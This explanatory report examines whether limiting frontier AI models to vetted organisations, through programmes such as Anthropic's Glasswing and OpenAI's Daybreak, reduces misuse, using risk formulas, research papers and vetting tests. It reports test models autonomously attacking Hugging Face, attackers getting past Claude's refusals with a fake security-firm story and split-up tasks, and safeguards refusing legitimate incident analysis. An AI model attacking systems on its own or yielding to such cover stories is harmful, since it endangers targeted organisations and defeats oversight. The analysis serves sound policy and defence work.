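# Does enterprise-only access to frontier AI models lower misuse risk?

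## What is enterprise-only access, and who has used it?

Enterprise-only access, also called restricted access, means offering an AI model, or its most dangerous capabilities, only to organisations that the developer has approved. Two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have used it since early 2026 for models that can find and exploit software flaws, and Anthropic now also applies it to advanced biology. The public gets a version with tighter safeguards or, in some cases, nothing. The companies hope to equip defenders of computer systems before attackers get equally good tools. People disagree about whether this prevents harm or only sends attackers to stolen accounts, resellers and rival models.

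### Hosted models and misuse

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. It can write text and code and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets during training, and whoever has the weights controls the model.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Customers' software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), and each request carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. The developer can therefore refuse a customer, block a request, check the logs for abuse or shut the model off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic shut off two models for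 every user in June 2026, after a White House directive against their use by foreign nationals. The developer has none of these controls over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot see what people do with their copies or take the copies back. Restricted access is therefore an option only for hosted models, and only as long as nobody steals the weights.

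Misuse means that a person or group deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Harm that a model causes unprompted is a separate problem. In July 2026, for instance, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out an attack on the AI company Hugging Face on their own, as Forlini (2026) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. Restricting access to selected customers would not have prevented that attack.

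Most of the misuse at issue here is hacking. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, an exploit is the code or technique that uses it, and a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Defenders need the same skills as attackers. A hospital's security team may want a working exploit to test a patch, while a gang may want the same exploit to extort the hospital. Their requests can be identical, so a developer might consider who is asking. Biology raises the same problem. Anthropic blocks professional biology and drug development queries on its public Claude Fable models because the answers could be used for either legitimate work or harm.

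### Three forms of restriction

The strictest form of enterprise-only access is the invitation-only group. The developer chooses the members, lets them prompt the model directly and more or less as they like, and gives no one else access. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, the model at the centre of its *Project Glasswing* (2026), and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

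To join a verification tier, a user applies to the developer, which checks who the applicant is and what they want the model for (banks call the equivalent "know your customer"). The developer then relaxes two safeguards for that account, the model's trained refusals and the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example using a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit for the flaw. The same model on a verified account wrote the exploit and a demonstration server to run it against, but would not attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for a smaller set of approved defenders, also built the live attack and tested it on a demonstration machine.

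OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, not much more capable. Verification often reduces refusals more than it adds capability, since the public already has a closely related model. How much refusals fall depends heavily on the tier. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading public model, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with lower-tier approval. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the upper tier, completed 95.0%.

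The remaining form is a product that returns only finished outputs, so the customer never prompts the restricted model. Claude Security, for example, scans a company's code with a Mythos model and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches, which a human must review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model towards harm, and that someone who can only receive a patch has much less opportunity to do so. This argument is sound but incomplete, because a detailed account of a flaw is also useful to an attacker. The safeguard therefore depends heavily on the condition that customers scan only code they own.

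An ordinary paid business plan is none of these. It provides administrative controls and larger usage limits, but the model keeps its standard safeguards. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract does not by itself guarantee access to its cyber programme.

### From the GPT-3 waiting list to Mythos 5.2

OpenAI set an earlier precedent in June 2020, when it opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers through a waiting list. The worries then were spam, harassment and fake grassroots campaigns. OpenAI dropped the list in November 2021, saying progress on safeguards had made this possible.

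The current round began in February 2026 with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber (VPNCentral, *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*). The program started as a limited pilot. In April, OpenAI began expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to the news site TestingCatalog.

Anthropic began far more narrowly, announcing Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extending access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, puts the initial group at roughly 50 and adds about 150 more, from over 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company chose organisations whose code could cause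 catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Anthropic therefore gave access to about 200 organisations and OpenAI to thousands of people, but the companies restricted different things. OpenAI's approved users got a more permissive version of a model already on sale, whereas Anthropic didn't sell any version of Mythos Preview to the public. That difference shrank later in June, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as its public Fable 5 but with some safeguards lifted.

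OpenAI introduced a wider cybersecurity initiative called Daybreak in May, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. On 10 August it divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for its specialised cyber models. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws and develop new exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was released broadly but, as Forlini reported, OpenAI kept its most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers that included the US government. On 5 November OpenAI added another restricted model, introduced in its *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

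Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models over the autumn. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was available in September only to a set of US organisations, and the first participants had joined a parallel scheme for biologists, the Life Sciences Verification Program. On 6 October the company relaunched its Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move into the highest. Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for access through either programme.

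The table shows the tiers at the start of December 2026, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak. In the table, "penetration testing" means an authorised attack on a system to find its weak points.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real |
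| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each; the US government takes part in the review | Offensive testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on earlier models, but standard safeguards on the newest |
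| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

The tiers in the lower rows are not strictly enterprise-only. An independent researcher with a consumer subscription and a government photo ID can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The safeguards on that tier still block the more offensive work. OpenAI, by contrast, has narrowed access to its top tier, Red. In August it offered both Daybreak tiers to approved individuals, but by the end of November individuals could no longer apply for Red.

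### Why the developers restrict, and what they earn from it

To justify restricting access, Anthropic argued in April that its model could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, that others would soon have similar models, and that defenders needed access first. Its stated goal was to let users deploy such models at scale once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs.

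In its June announcement, Anthropic wrote that those safeguards would have to be highly robust and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them. It also expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, possibly with no protection against misuse. These statements amount to an admission that restricting access gives defenders time and does little else. In August, the company said Glasswing had given defenders "a window of time" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. OpenAI similarly wrote that month that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare".

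Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about a week after saying that nobody had adequate safeguards, which complicates the account. The most likely explanation is that the missing safeguards were ones precise enough to tell a defender from an attacker, and that Fable 5 shipped with blunt ones that blocked much dual-use cyber work regardless of who asked. The window was also short, as OpenAI had a model with comparable abilities on general release by September, three months into Anthropic's window of 6 to 12 months, though with safeguards in place.

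Others see a business motive as well. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* observed that selective access lets the companies keep hacking tools out of the wrong hands and still charge for them, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing. Selective access also gives them power over the cybersecurity industry. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and a security firm without access may struggle to match a competitor that has it. According to Forlini, OpenAI counts on defensive cybersecurity for a vital part of its income and has made such sales one of its new revenue chief's top priorities.

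Anthropic's current prices don't suggest that it charges extra for restricted access. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $40 per million output tokens, the same as the publicly available Fable 5.2. The earlier Mythos Preview was to cost participants $25 and $125 once the free credits ran out. Anthropic has offered up to $100 million in Glasswing credits, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support. Free credits are also a common way to win customers. A commercial motive would not make the restriction useless, but it would give the companies a reason to approve more customers than caution alone would suggest.

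### Where the restriction can fail

Attackers can gain access to a restricted model in five ways, and the companies' rules show that they have considered all five. The developer can mistakenly approve a front company or a customer with bad intentions. A genuine customer can use the model for work it doesn't have permission to do; Anthropic, for example, treats serving outside clients without explicit approval as grounds for removal. An insider, such as one of the 75 people on an approved red team, can use the model for private ends or pass on its output. An outsider can steal a credential and pose as the customer, which is why Anthropic makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys every seven days and will stop accepting the keys on that tier from 15 December 2026. Finally, an account holder can resell access to people unknown to the developer. OpenAI forbids this, along with proxying,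 which means relaying other people's requests through an approved account.

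## How can one tell harm prevented from harm moved elsewhere?

A fall in misuse of a restricted model does not prove that the restriction prevented harm. A ransomware gang that cannot get Mythos 5.2 may run the same attack with a rival's public model or an open-weight one, and its victims may lose nearly as much. Displacement occurs when a restriction moves harm to another tool, route or victim instead of preventing it. To tell prevention from displacement, one has to ask how much more damage attackers could do with the restricted model than with their substitute, meaning the best other tool they can get.

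### A formula for extra harm

Divide attackers into types and take three numbers for each type. N is the number of attackers, L is the loss that each would cause in a year with the best substitute, and D is the uplift, the fraction by which the model would raise that loss. If everyone could use the model without safeguards, then

extra harm = N × L × D

With D at 0.3, a gang that would cause $1 million of damage with the substitute causes $1.3 million with the model, so a restriction can prevent only the extra $300,000. D alone is a poor guide to risk, because a small fraction of a large loss can be larger than a large fraction of a small one. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

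Restricted access multiplies the extra harm by q, the probability that an attacker of a given type obtains the model anyway, for instance with a stolen credential. A public release with safeguards multiplies it by s, the share of the uplift that those attackers still extract, for instance by wording requests so that the model doesn't refuse them. N, L and D are the same in both cases, so restriction leaves less harm from that type of attacker than safeguarded release only when q is smaller than s.

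That rule assumes that the restricted model has no safeguards. A developer could keep some, which would reduce the harm from a leak but also hinder approved defenders. D doesn't affect which policy prevents more harm, but it determines how much the choice matters. When substitutes are nearly as good as the model, neither policy prevents much harm.

Risk modellers already use formulas like this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. L combines the last three factors.

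### A worked example

All the inputs in this table are invented. D is 0.3 for every type of attacker and s is 20%.

| Attackers | Number | Loss each | Extra harm, no restriction | q | Restricted access only | Safeguarded public release only | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill | 900 | 1 | 270 | 1% | 3 | 54 | 56 |
| Organised | 90 | 20 | 540 | 10% | 54 | 108 | 151 |
| State-backed | 10 | 200 | 600 | 60% | 360 | 120 | 408 |
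| Total | 1,000 | | 1,410 | | 417 | 282 | 615 |

Restriction stops nearly all the extra harm from low-skill attackers and most of it from organised ones, but state-backed attackers cause 86% of what remains. Safeguarded release does better overall because it limits the ten state-backed attackers to 20% of the uplift. Restriction would do better if s were above about 30%, if state-backed attackers had less than about a 38% chance of getting in, or if each of them caused a loss below about 88 instead of 200.

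The example also shows that counting only misuse of the restricted model can greatly overstate the harm prevented. The 1,000 attackers cause losses of 4,700 if they use only substitutes. Unrestricted release raises the total to 6,110, and restriction lowers it to about 5,117. Restriction therefore cuts total losses by 16%, while the expected number of attackers using the model falls by 98%, from 1,000 to 24. A developer that looks only at abuse on its own servers will see a drop of something like 98%.

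The last column is closest to current practice, since Anthropic sells public Fable models alongside the restricted Mythos ones. An attacker can try both routes. If success on each is independent, the attacker keeps a share q + s − qs of the uplift, and the total is 615, more than under either policy alone. The total could be as low as 522 if the same attackers tend to succeed on both routes, and as high as 699 if different attackers succeed on each. A developer may still have good reason to offer both, since the formula does not count the benefits of giving the public a useful product and defenders a more permissive one.

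Suppose that substitutes improve and close half of D. The totals for restriction and safeguarded release fall to about 208 and 141, and restriction prevents about 497 units of harm instead of 993. The ranking stays the same as long as s does, which depends on how the safeguards fail. If they fail completely for one attacker in five, s remains 20%. But if every attacker gets a weakened model worth a fifth of the original uplift, the improved substitute is better than the public version, which then adds no harm. A leaked copy of the restricted model would still add some. Better substitutes can therefore strengthen the case for public release as well as weaken the case for restriction.

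### Which baseline to use

D depends on what one compares the model with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives several possible baselines, including human performance, the models available in some past year and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found that they were inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Murray and colleagues use a baseline of little or no AI, so their uplift figures would overstate D wherever attackers already have a capable substitute.

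Today's best substitute is the right baseline for judging whether one developer's restriction prevents harm, but a bad one for judging the industry as a whole. If ten models in a row each add 10% to what attackers could do with the one before, the increase over the best substitute never exceeds 10%, yet attackers end up able to do about 2.6 times as much damage as when they started. GovAI reports that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their protections once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* also raises the worry that each company might behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

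### Whom a restriction delays

The worked example treats q as fixed, but a capability spreads over time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups wait for it. Under restriction, sophisticated adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at one random time and the wider population of defenders at another. A substitute can be a rival's release, a stolen copy of the restricted model, or access bought through a middleman, so the paper combines routes that q and D separate.

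If each group acquires substitutes at a constant rate λ, its chance of having one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of restriction, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding the capability and defenders 50%. Restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders whenever adversaries acquire substitutes faster. This could easily happen if a criminal group can steal or buy access while a small hospital cannot.

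It does not follow that release is better. Opportunistic attackers, who have neither the skill nor the money to find another route, would gain almost the full uplift from a release. Commey therefore works out, for a simplified version of the model, how fast sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before broad release beats control:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here ρ is the discount rate, which gives later harm less weight. Commey sets it at 0.35 a year. θ is the net loss from release, after counting its benefits, if sophisticated adversaries would otherwise never get the capability, divided by the discounted harm they would do if they had it from the start. At θ = 0.5, release is better if adversaries would otherwise find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. At θ = 0.8, that average would have to be within about nine months. If θ is 1 or more, for example because opportunistic misuse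 is severe, control is better however quickly adversaries would find a substitute.

Commey also ranks four policies: controlled access, a head start for chosen defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, safeguarded open weights came first in 43.6% and controlled access in 18.3%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the input ranges Commey chose. Controlled access came first in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones.

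The ranking is of little use for judging the choice that Anthropic and OpenAI face. Commey's public options are all downloadable models, and the paper assumes that sophisticated adversaries can remove their safeguards, which amounts to setting s at 100% for those adversaries. A hosted public model, by contrast, keeps its safeguards on the developer's servers. Some of the paper's other choices favor restriction. Commey assumes that controlled access allows only 4% of the opportunistic misuse that minimally restricted open weights would, and leaves out leaks from the defenders who get a head start. The paper also uses constant, independent rates, which can't represent a single open-weight release that equips everyone on the same day.

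### When a head start is worth its cost

A head start protects people only if defenders turn their access into working protection before adversaries catch up and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, Commey puts the chance of this at

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Suppose defenders take two years on average to deploy and adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then works only 11% of the time, and even an unlimited one would barely improve on that. With Commey's main illustrative values, under which defenders deploy in about five months and adversaries need about a year, the same head start works 70% of the time. The speed of patching can therefore matter more than the length of the window.

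Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, ask how long the window should be. In their game, an AI company commits to a release date, and a defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. Each side attempts one step per week. The defender has to find the flaw, then build, test and ship a patch, which about 11% of users install per week. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it is out.

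The estimated weekly success rates show why the head start helps. When both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to build an exploit, and the defender needs about 10 to ship a patch. An attacker who has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly 12 weeks. As the model shared by both sides improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and the defender's losses hardly changed.

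The company in the game weighs the reduction in losses against a cost for each week it withholds the model. The best window is longer when the new model is a bigger advance and shorter when delay costs more. For Mythos Preview and two flaws, Landolt and colleagues calculate a window of 24 weeks, which reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. With one flaw, the window is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had to choose the cost of delay because public data give no basis for it, and they say the result identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

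Some form of head start was best in 95% of their random trials for Mythos Preview. This result is less robust than it sounds because the trials varied only the success rates, which came from five experts simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In every trial, the attacker stays a full generation behind until the window closes, and the public version has no safeguards. The game in effect compares a q of zero with an s of 100%, so restriction is bound to look good apart from the drawbacks of delay. At Commey's illustrative rate, adversaries would have about a 35% chance of catching up within the 168 days.

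### Choosing which defenders get access

Neither paper explains which defenders a developer should approve. A strategy called differential access is meant to address this, and it has three settings. Under "promote access", meant for lower-risk capabilities, the developer makes the model widely available and may subsidise defenders who would be slow to adopt it. Under "manage access", the developer checks identities and gives more trusted users more permissive tiers, as OpenAI does with Daybreak. "Deny by default" is for capabilities that could, for instance, give a small criminal group the power of a state. The developer gives access to only a few defenders, or may instead run the model for them and share the results. Project Glasswing began close to "deny by default".

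The strategy ranks defenders by criticality, meaning how many others depend on them, and by maturity, meaning how well they can secure and use the model. Large cloud companies and makers of operating systems score highly on both. Fixing a flaw at such a supplier protects everyone who depends on it, and a breach there can spread widely. For example, attackers who tampered with a SolarWinds software update reached about 18,000 organisations. Water and power companies are also critical but often lack security staff, so they need help as well as access. Independent security researchers are less critical, but they can find flaws in software that many others use.

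The strategy uses a model's capability as a stand-in for risk, which is a weakness because a very capable model may add little harm if an equally capable one is free to download. The strategy partly allows for this by favouring promotion once open models have caught up, but a developer that looked only at test scores could restrict a model for no benefit.

Approving more defenders creates a harder problem, because it gives attackers more targets, and the organisations that most need help are often the easiest to break into. Suppose a determined attacker can try every approved organisation and has a 0.5% chance (another invented figure) of success at each. With 50 organisations, q is about 22%. With 200, roughly the size of Glasswing after its June expansion, it is about 63%. But a narrow programme leaves most defenders without the model, while some attackers find another way to get it or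 something like it.

### Which of these quantities anyone has measured

The number of attackers and the losses they cause are among the least certain inputs. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate how AI would change one type of ransomware attack, and nine took part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about the chance that each step of an attack succeeds. Experts simulated by a language model gave estimates of these quantities up to 70% lower than the human estimates. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. In the worked example, reducing the loss per state-backed attacker by a little over half was enough to reverse the ranking, so disagreement on this scale could easily change which policy looks better.

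Researchers have measured parts of D, but mostly as differences in test scores. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Commey cautions that such a lag doesn't measure how long a particular attacker needs to obtain and use a substitute. Most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with existing tools, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

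Tests of safeguards provide some evidence on s, but they measure the share of harmful requests that get through, not the share of harm, and one request that is useful to an attacker may matter more than a hundred trivial ones. There are data on how quickly defenders fix flaws, and Landolt and colleagues base their rate of patch adoption on an industry average of 63 days. But Commey lists as unmeasured both the time from model access to deployed protection and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Safeguards did block such work when Hugging Face investigated the July attack on its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so its staff had to use an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines.

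No one has measured q directly. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes the time sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft and resale. The best available evidence on q is how often similar barriers fail, such as customer checks at banks and cloud companies, controls on insiders, and limits on chip exports.

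## How well does vetting keep the wrong customers out?

Vetting lowers q, the chance that an attacker obtains the restricted model, only for attackers who apply, either in their own name or through a front company. It can't stop someone who steals an approved customer's credentials. A thorough check covers the applicant's legal identity, owners, stated purpose and security, and the developer repeats it as circumstances change. OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed requirements on most of these points, but not how often their checks fail. The closest evidence comes from undercover tests in other fields, in which testers with invented companies or thin cover stories often got what they asked for.

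### What applicants have to show

Anthropic and OpenAI both use the identity-checking firm Persona. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals must show a physical government photo ID, not a scan or photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI asks individuals for a government ID and considers other signals, such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that Persona checks the business if OpenAI requests it, and OpenAI then reviews eligibility and suitability itself. These steps tie an account to a real person and a registered company, and may deter criminals who don't want to show their faces. They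 don't establish whether the company does real work or whom the person is acting for.

Finding out who controls a company is harder. Banks look for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, because the names on the registration may belong to stand-ins. Anthropic tightened its ownership rule because Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from a region where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such regions. A Singapore firm owned by a Beijing group through a Luxembourg holding company would be ineligible. If the Beijing group held only 45%, the firm would pass the 50% test, but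 Anthropic would still have to judge whether the stake amounted to control.

Such a rule depends on knowing who the owners are. Anthropic's published list of what a business must supply doesn't include ownership documents, although Anthropic could ask for them during a review or buy the data elsewhere. A registration number often won't reveal the owners. In March 2025, for example, the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government.

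Ten months after Anthropic announced its ownership rule, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) cited reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had got round it with overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. According to *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026), unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Ant had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, "through workarounds". These reports are weak evidence about vetting for restricted access, because Claude Code is an ordinary product with much lighter checks than the Mythos models. But they suggest that the ownership rule alone didn't keep out even large, well-known companies.

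The developers' questions about purpose vary by tier. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires little beyond proof of identity, a description of the applicant's security work and a promise to follow basic security practices. Red Team Access requires evidence that Anthropic can check independently. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for consideration with a recognised testing accreditation, for instance, or with a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

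- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

This evidence shows competence better than it shows good intentions. A skilled group of attackers could earn a CVE credit by finding a flaw and reporting it. But Anthropic doesn't promise approval to everyone who meets the listed criteria. It also considers whether a government could compel access and whether the customer might pass the capabilities on, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI asks about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities and planned work, and considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

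The developers rely partly on promises and partly on technical controls to ensure that applicants' own security is adequate. Anthropic's Red Team customers must attest that they run background checks and use only devices that the organisation controls, which Anthropic can't easily verify. But Anthropic doesn't activate Red Team access until the customer has turned API keys off. OpenAI requires individuals to log in with a physical security key, but lets organisations attest that their staff use a login method that resists phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, it also limits API requests by default to internet addresses on an approved list. These measures mainly protect an honest customer's access from outsiders, and a front company could comply with all of them.

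A customer can also change after approval, for instance when a new owner buys it. OpenAI's programme terms require customers to guarantee that their answers are true and to report material changes. A false answer is a breach of contract, and OpenAI can demand more documents or suspend access at any time. Anthropic can also review, narrow or withdraw access. On its two upper tiers, customers can add only people from the team named in the application. Neither company's guide mentions a regular renewal date, and Anthropic did not require Glasswing members to get new approval for current models when it moved them to its highest tier.

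Repeat checks on ordinary Claude accounts seem to have been inconsistent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who reported passing a review on 31 October, then facing a second on 12 November and losing the account. Others kept their access after checks involving Chinese passports. Anthropic's rules concern location and company ownership, not nationality, so some closures may have been mistakes. But the article relies on users' reports, and Anthropic had published no totals.

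### What undercover tests have found

In the largest test, reported in *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers seeking an anonymous shell company, which has no real business and has owners who are hard to trace. They sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms that sell companies, in about 180 countries. International standards require these firms to identify their customers. The researchers randomly varied the emails so that some looked low-risk and others hinted at corruption or terrorist financing.

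In 48% of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more careful, and offering them extra money to ignore the rules made them much less careful.

The experiment shows how easily an attacker can buy a company with hidden owners, not how easily that company would pass OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetting. It has almost no relevance when access is limited to a few hundred hand-picked organisations, because a new shell company can't pass itself off as Apple or JPMorganChase. It matters much more when there are thousands of applicants, especially on tiers where the main evidence is a registration number and a description of the work. Even there, the comparison is imperfect,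 because a buyer of shell companies can try hundreds of sellers until one is careless, whereas someone who wants Mythos 5.2 has to convince Anthropic.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested a vetting process closer to a developer's own review. In 2007, its investigators created two fake companies and applied for licences to buy radioactive material that terrorists could use in a dirty bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted one licence within 28 days, without visiting the company. The investigators withdrew the other application, to the state of Maryland, when officials there said they would inspect the site.

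After the commission introduced visits to unfamiliar applicants, GAO tried again with three fake companies (*Nuclear Security*, 2016). Two failed because officials examined them closely. In the third case, officials accepted the company's assurances and issued a licence. The investigators showed the licence to one supplier and an altered copy to another, and the two agreed to sell them more material in total than the licence allowed. For *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), GAO used forged licences to buy material from two suppliers, without applying for a real one.

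Three tries are too few to estimate a failure rate; with one success, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The difference between the cases is more useful. The fake companies failed in the two cases where officials examined the business itself and succeeded in the one where officials trusted what the company told them. A developer can examine a few hundred organisations that closely, since it already knows most of them. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in depth.

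Vetting thousands of applicants in the same depth would be slow and expensive. Even for Red Team Access, the target review time is only two weeks, compared with two days for Defense Access, and Anthropic says high demand is already delaying Red Team reviews. Forged licences are less of a concern for AI companies because they record approvals in their own systems and don't have to trust a document from the customer.

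The worst result came from companies that make DNA to order. US government guidance recommends that they screen both the sequence and the customer. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 such companies had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. With the FBI's approval, they had ordered the fragments under a pseudonym for an organisation that does no laboratory work, and had disguised the sequences with simple tricks such as attaching harmless DNA.

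A company that doesn't recognise a dangerous sequence has little reason to look harder at the customer, so the test can't show how many companies would have refused this buyer if they had known what the order contained. An applicant for restricted access, by contrast, openly asks for dangerous capabilities, so the reviewer knows from the start to look closely at the customer. The result hardly applies to vetting a few hundred hand-picked organisations. It is more relevant to vetting thousands of applicants, because a reviewer with little time may not look twice at a routine description of defensive work.

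### Attackers who pose as defenders

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described attackers who used this kind of cover story on Claude. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were running defensive tests. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The group, which Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

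The operators had to persuade only the model, so this was not a failure of vetting. If anything, it supports vetting, because claiming to work for a security firm wouldn't by itself be enough to get Red Team Access. But an attacker would probably tell a human reviewer the same story.

Criminals have built more elaborate versions of that story. US prosecutors said in 2018 that the hacking group FIN7 had used a sham penetration-testing company, Combi Security, to recruit hackers. The company's website listed some of the group's victims as clients. A company like that could meet some of Anthropic's requirements for small testing firms, such as having public information about its services. It might also employ testers with genuine certificates, but it would probably have to forge the client reference.

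A real security company provides even better cover. Documents leaked in February 2024 showed that i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, had hacked foreign governments for Chinese state agencies. Anthropic's ownership rule would exclude i-Soon, but not a similar contractor in a country where Anthropic does business. An invitation-only programme protects better against sham companies than against real contractors like these, because a well-known organisation can also do secret work for a government.

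### What stricter vetting costs

A developer can admit fewer attackers by demanding more proof, but it will also refuse more defenders. Suppose 10,000 organisations and individuals apply and 1% are attackers. The error rates in this table are invented.

| | Lighter check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attacker gets in | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that a defender is refused | 5% | 20% |
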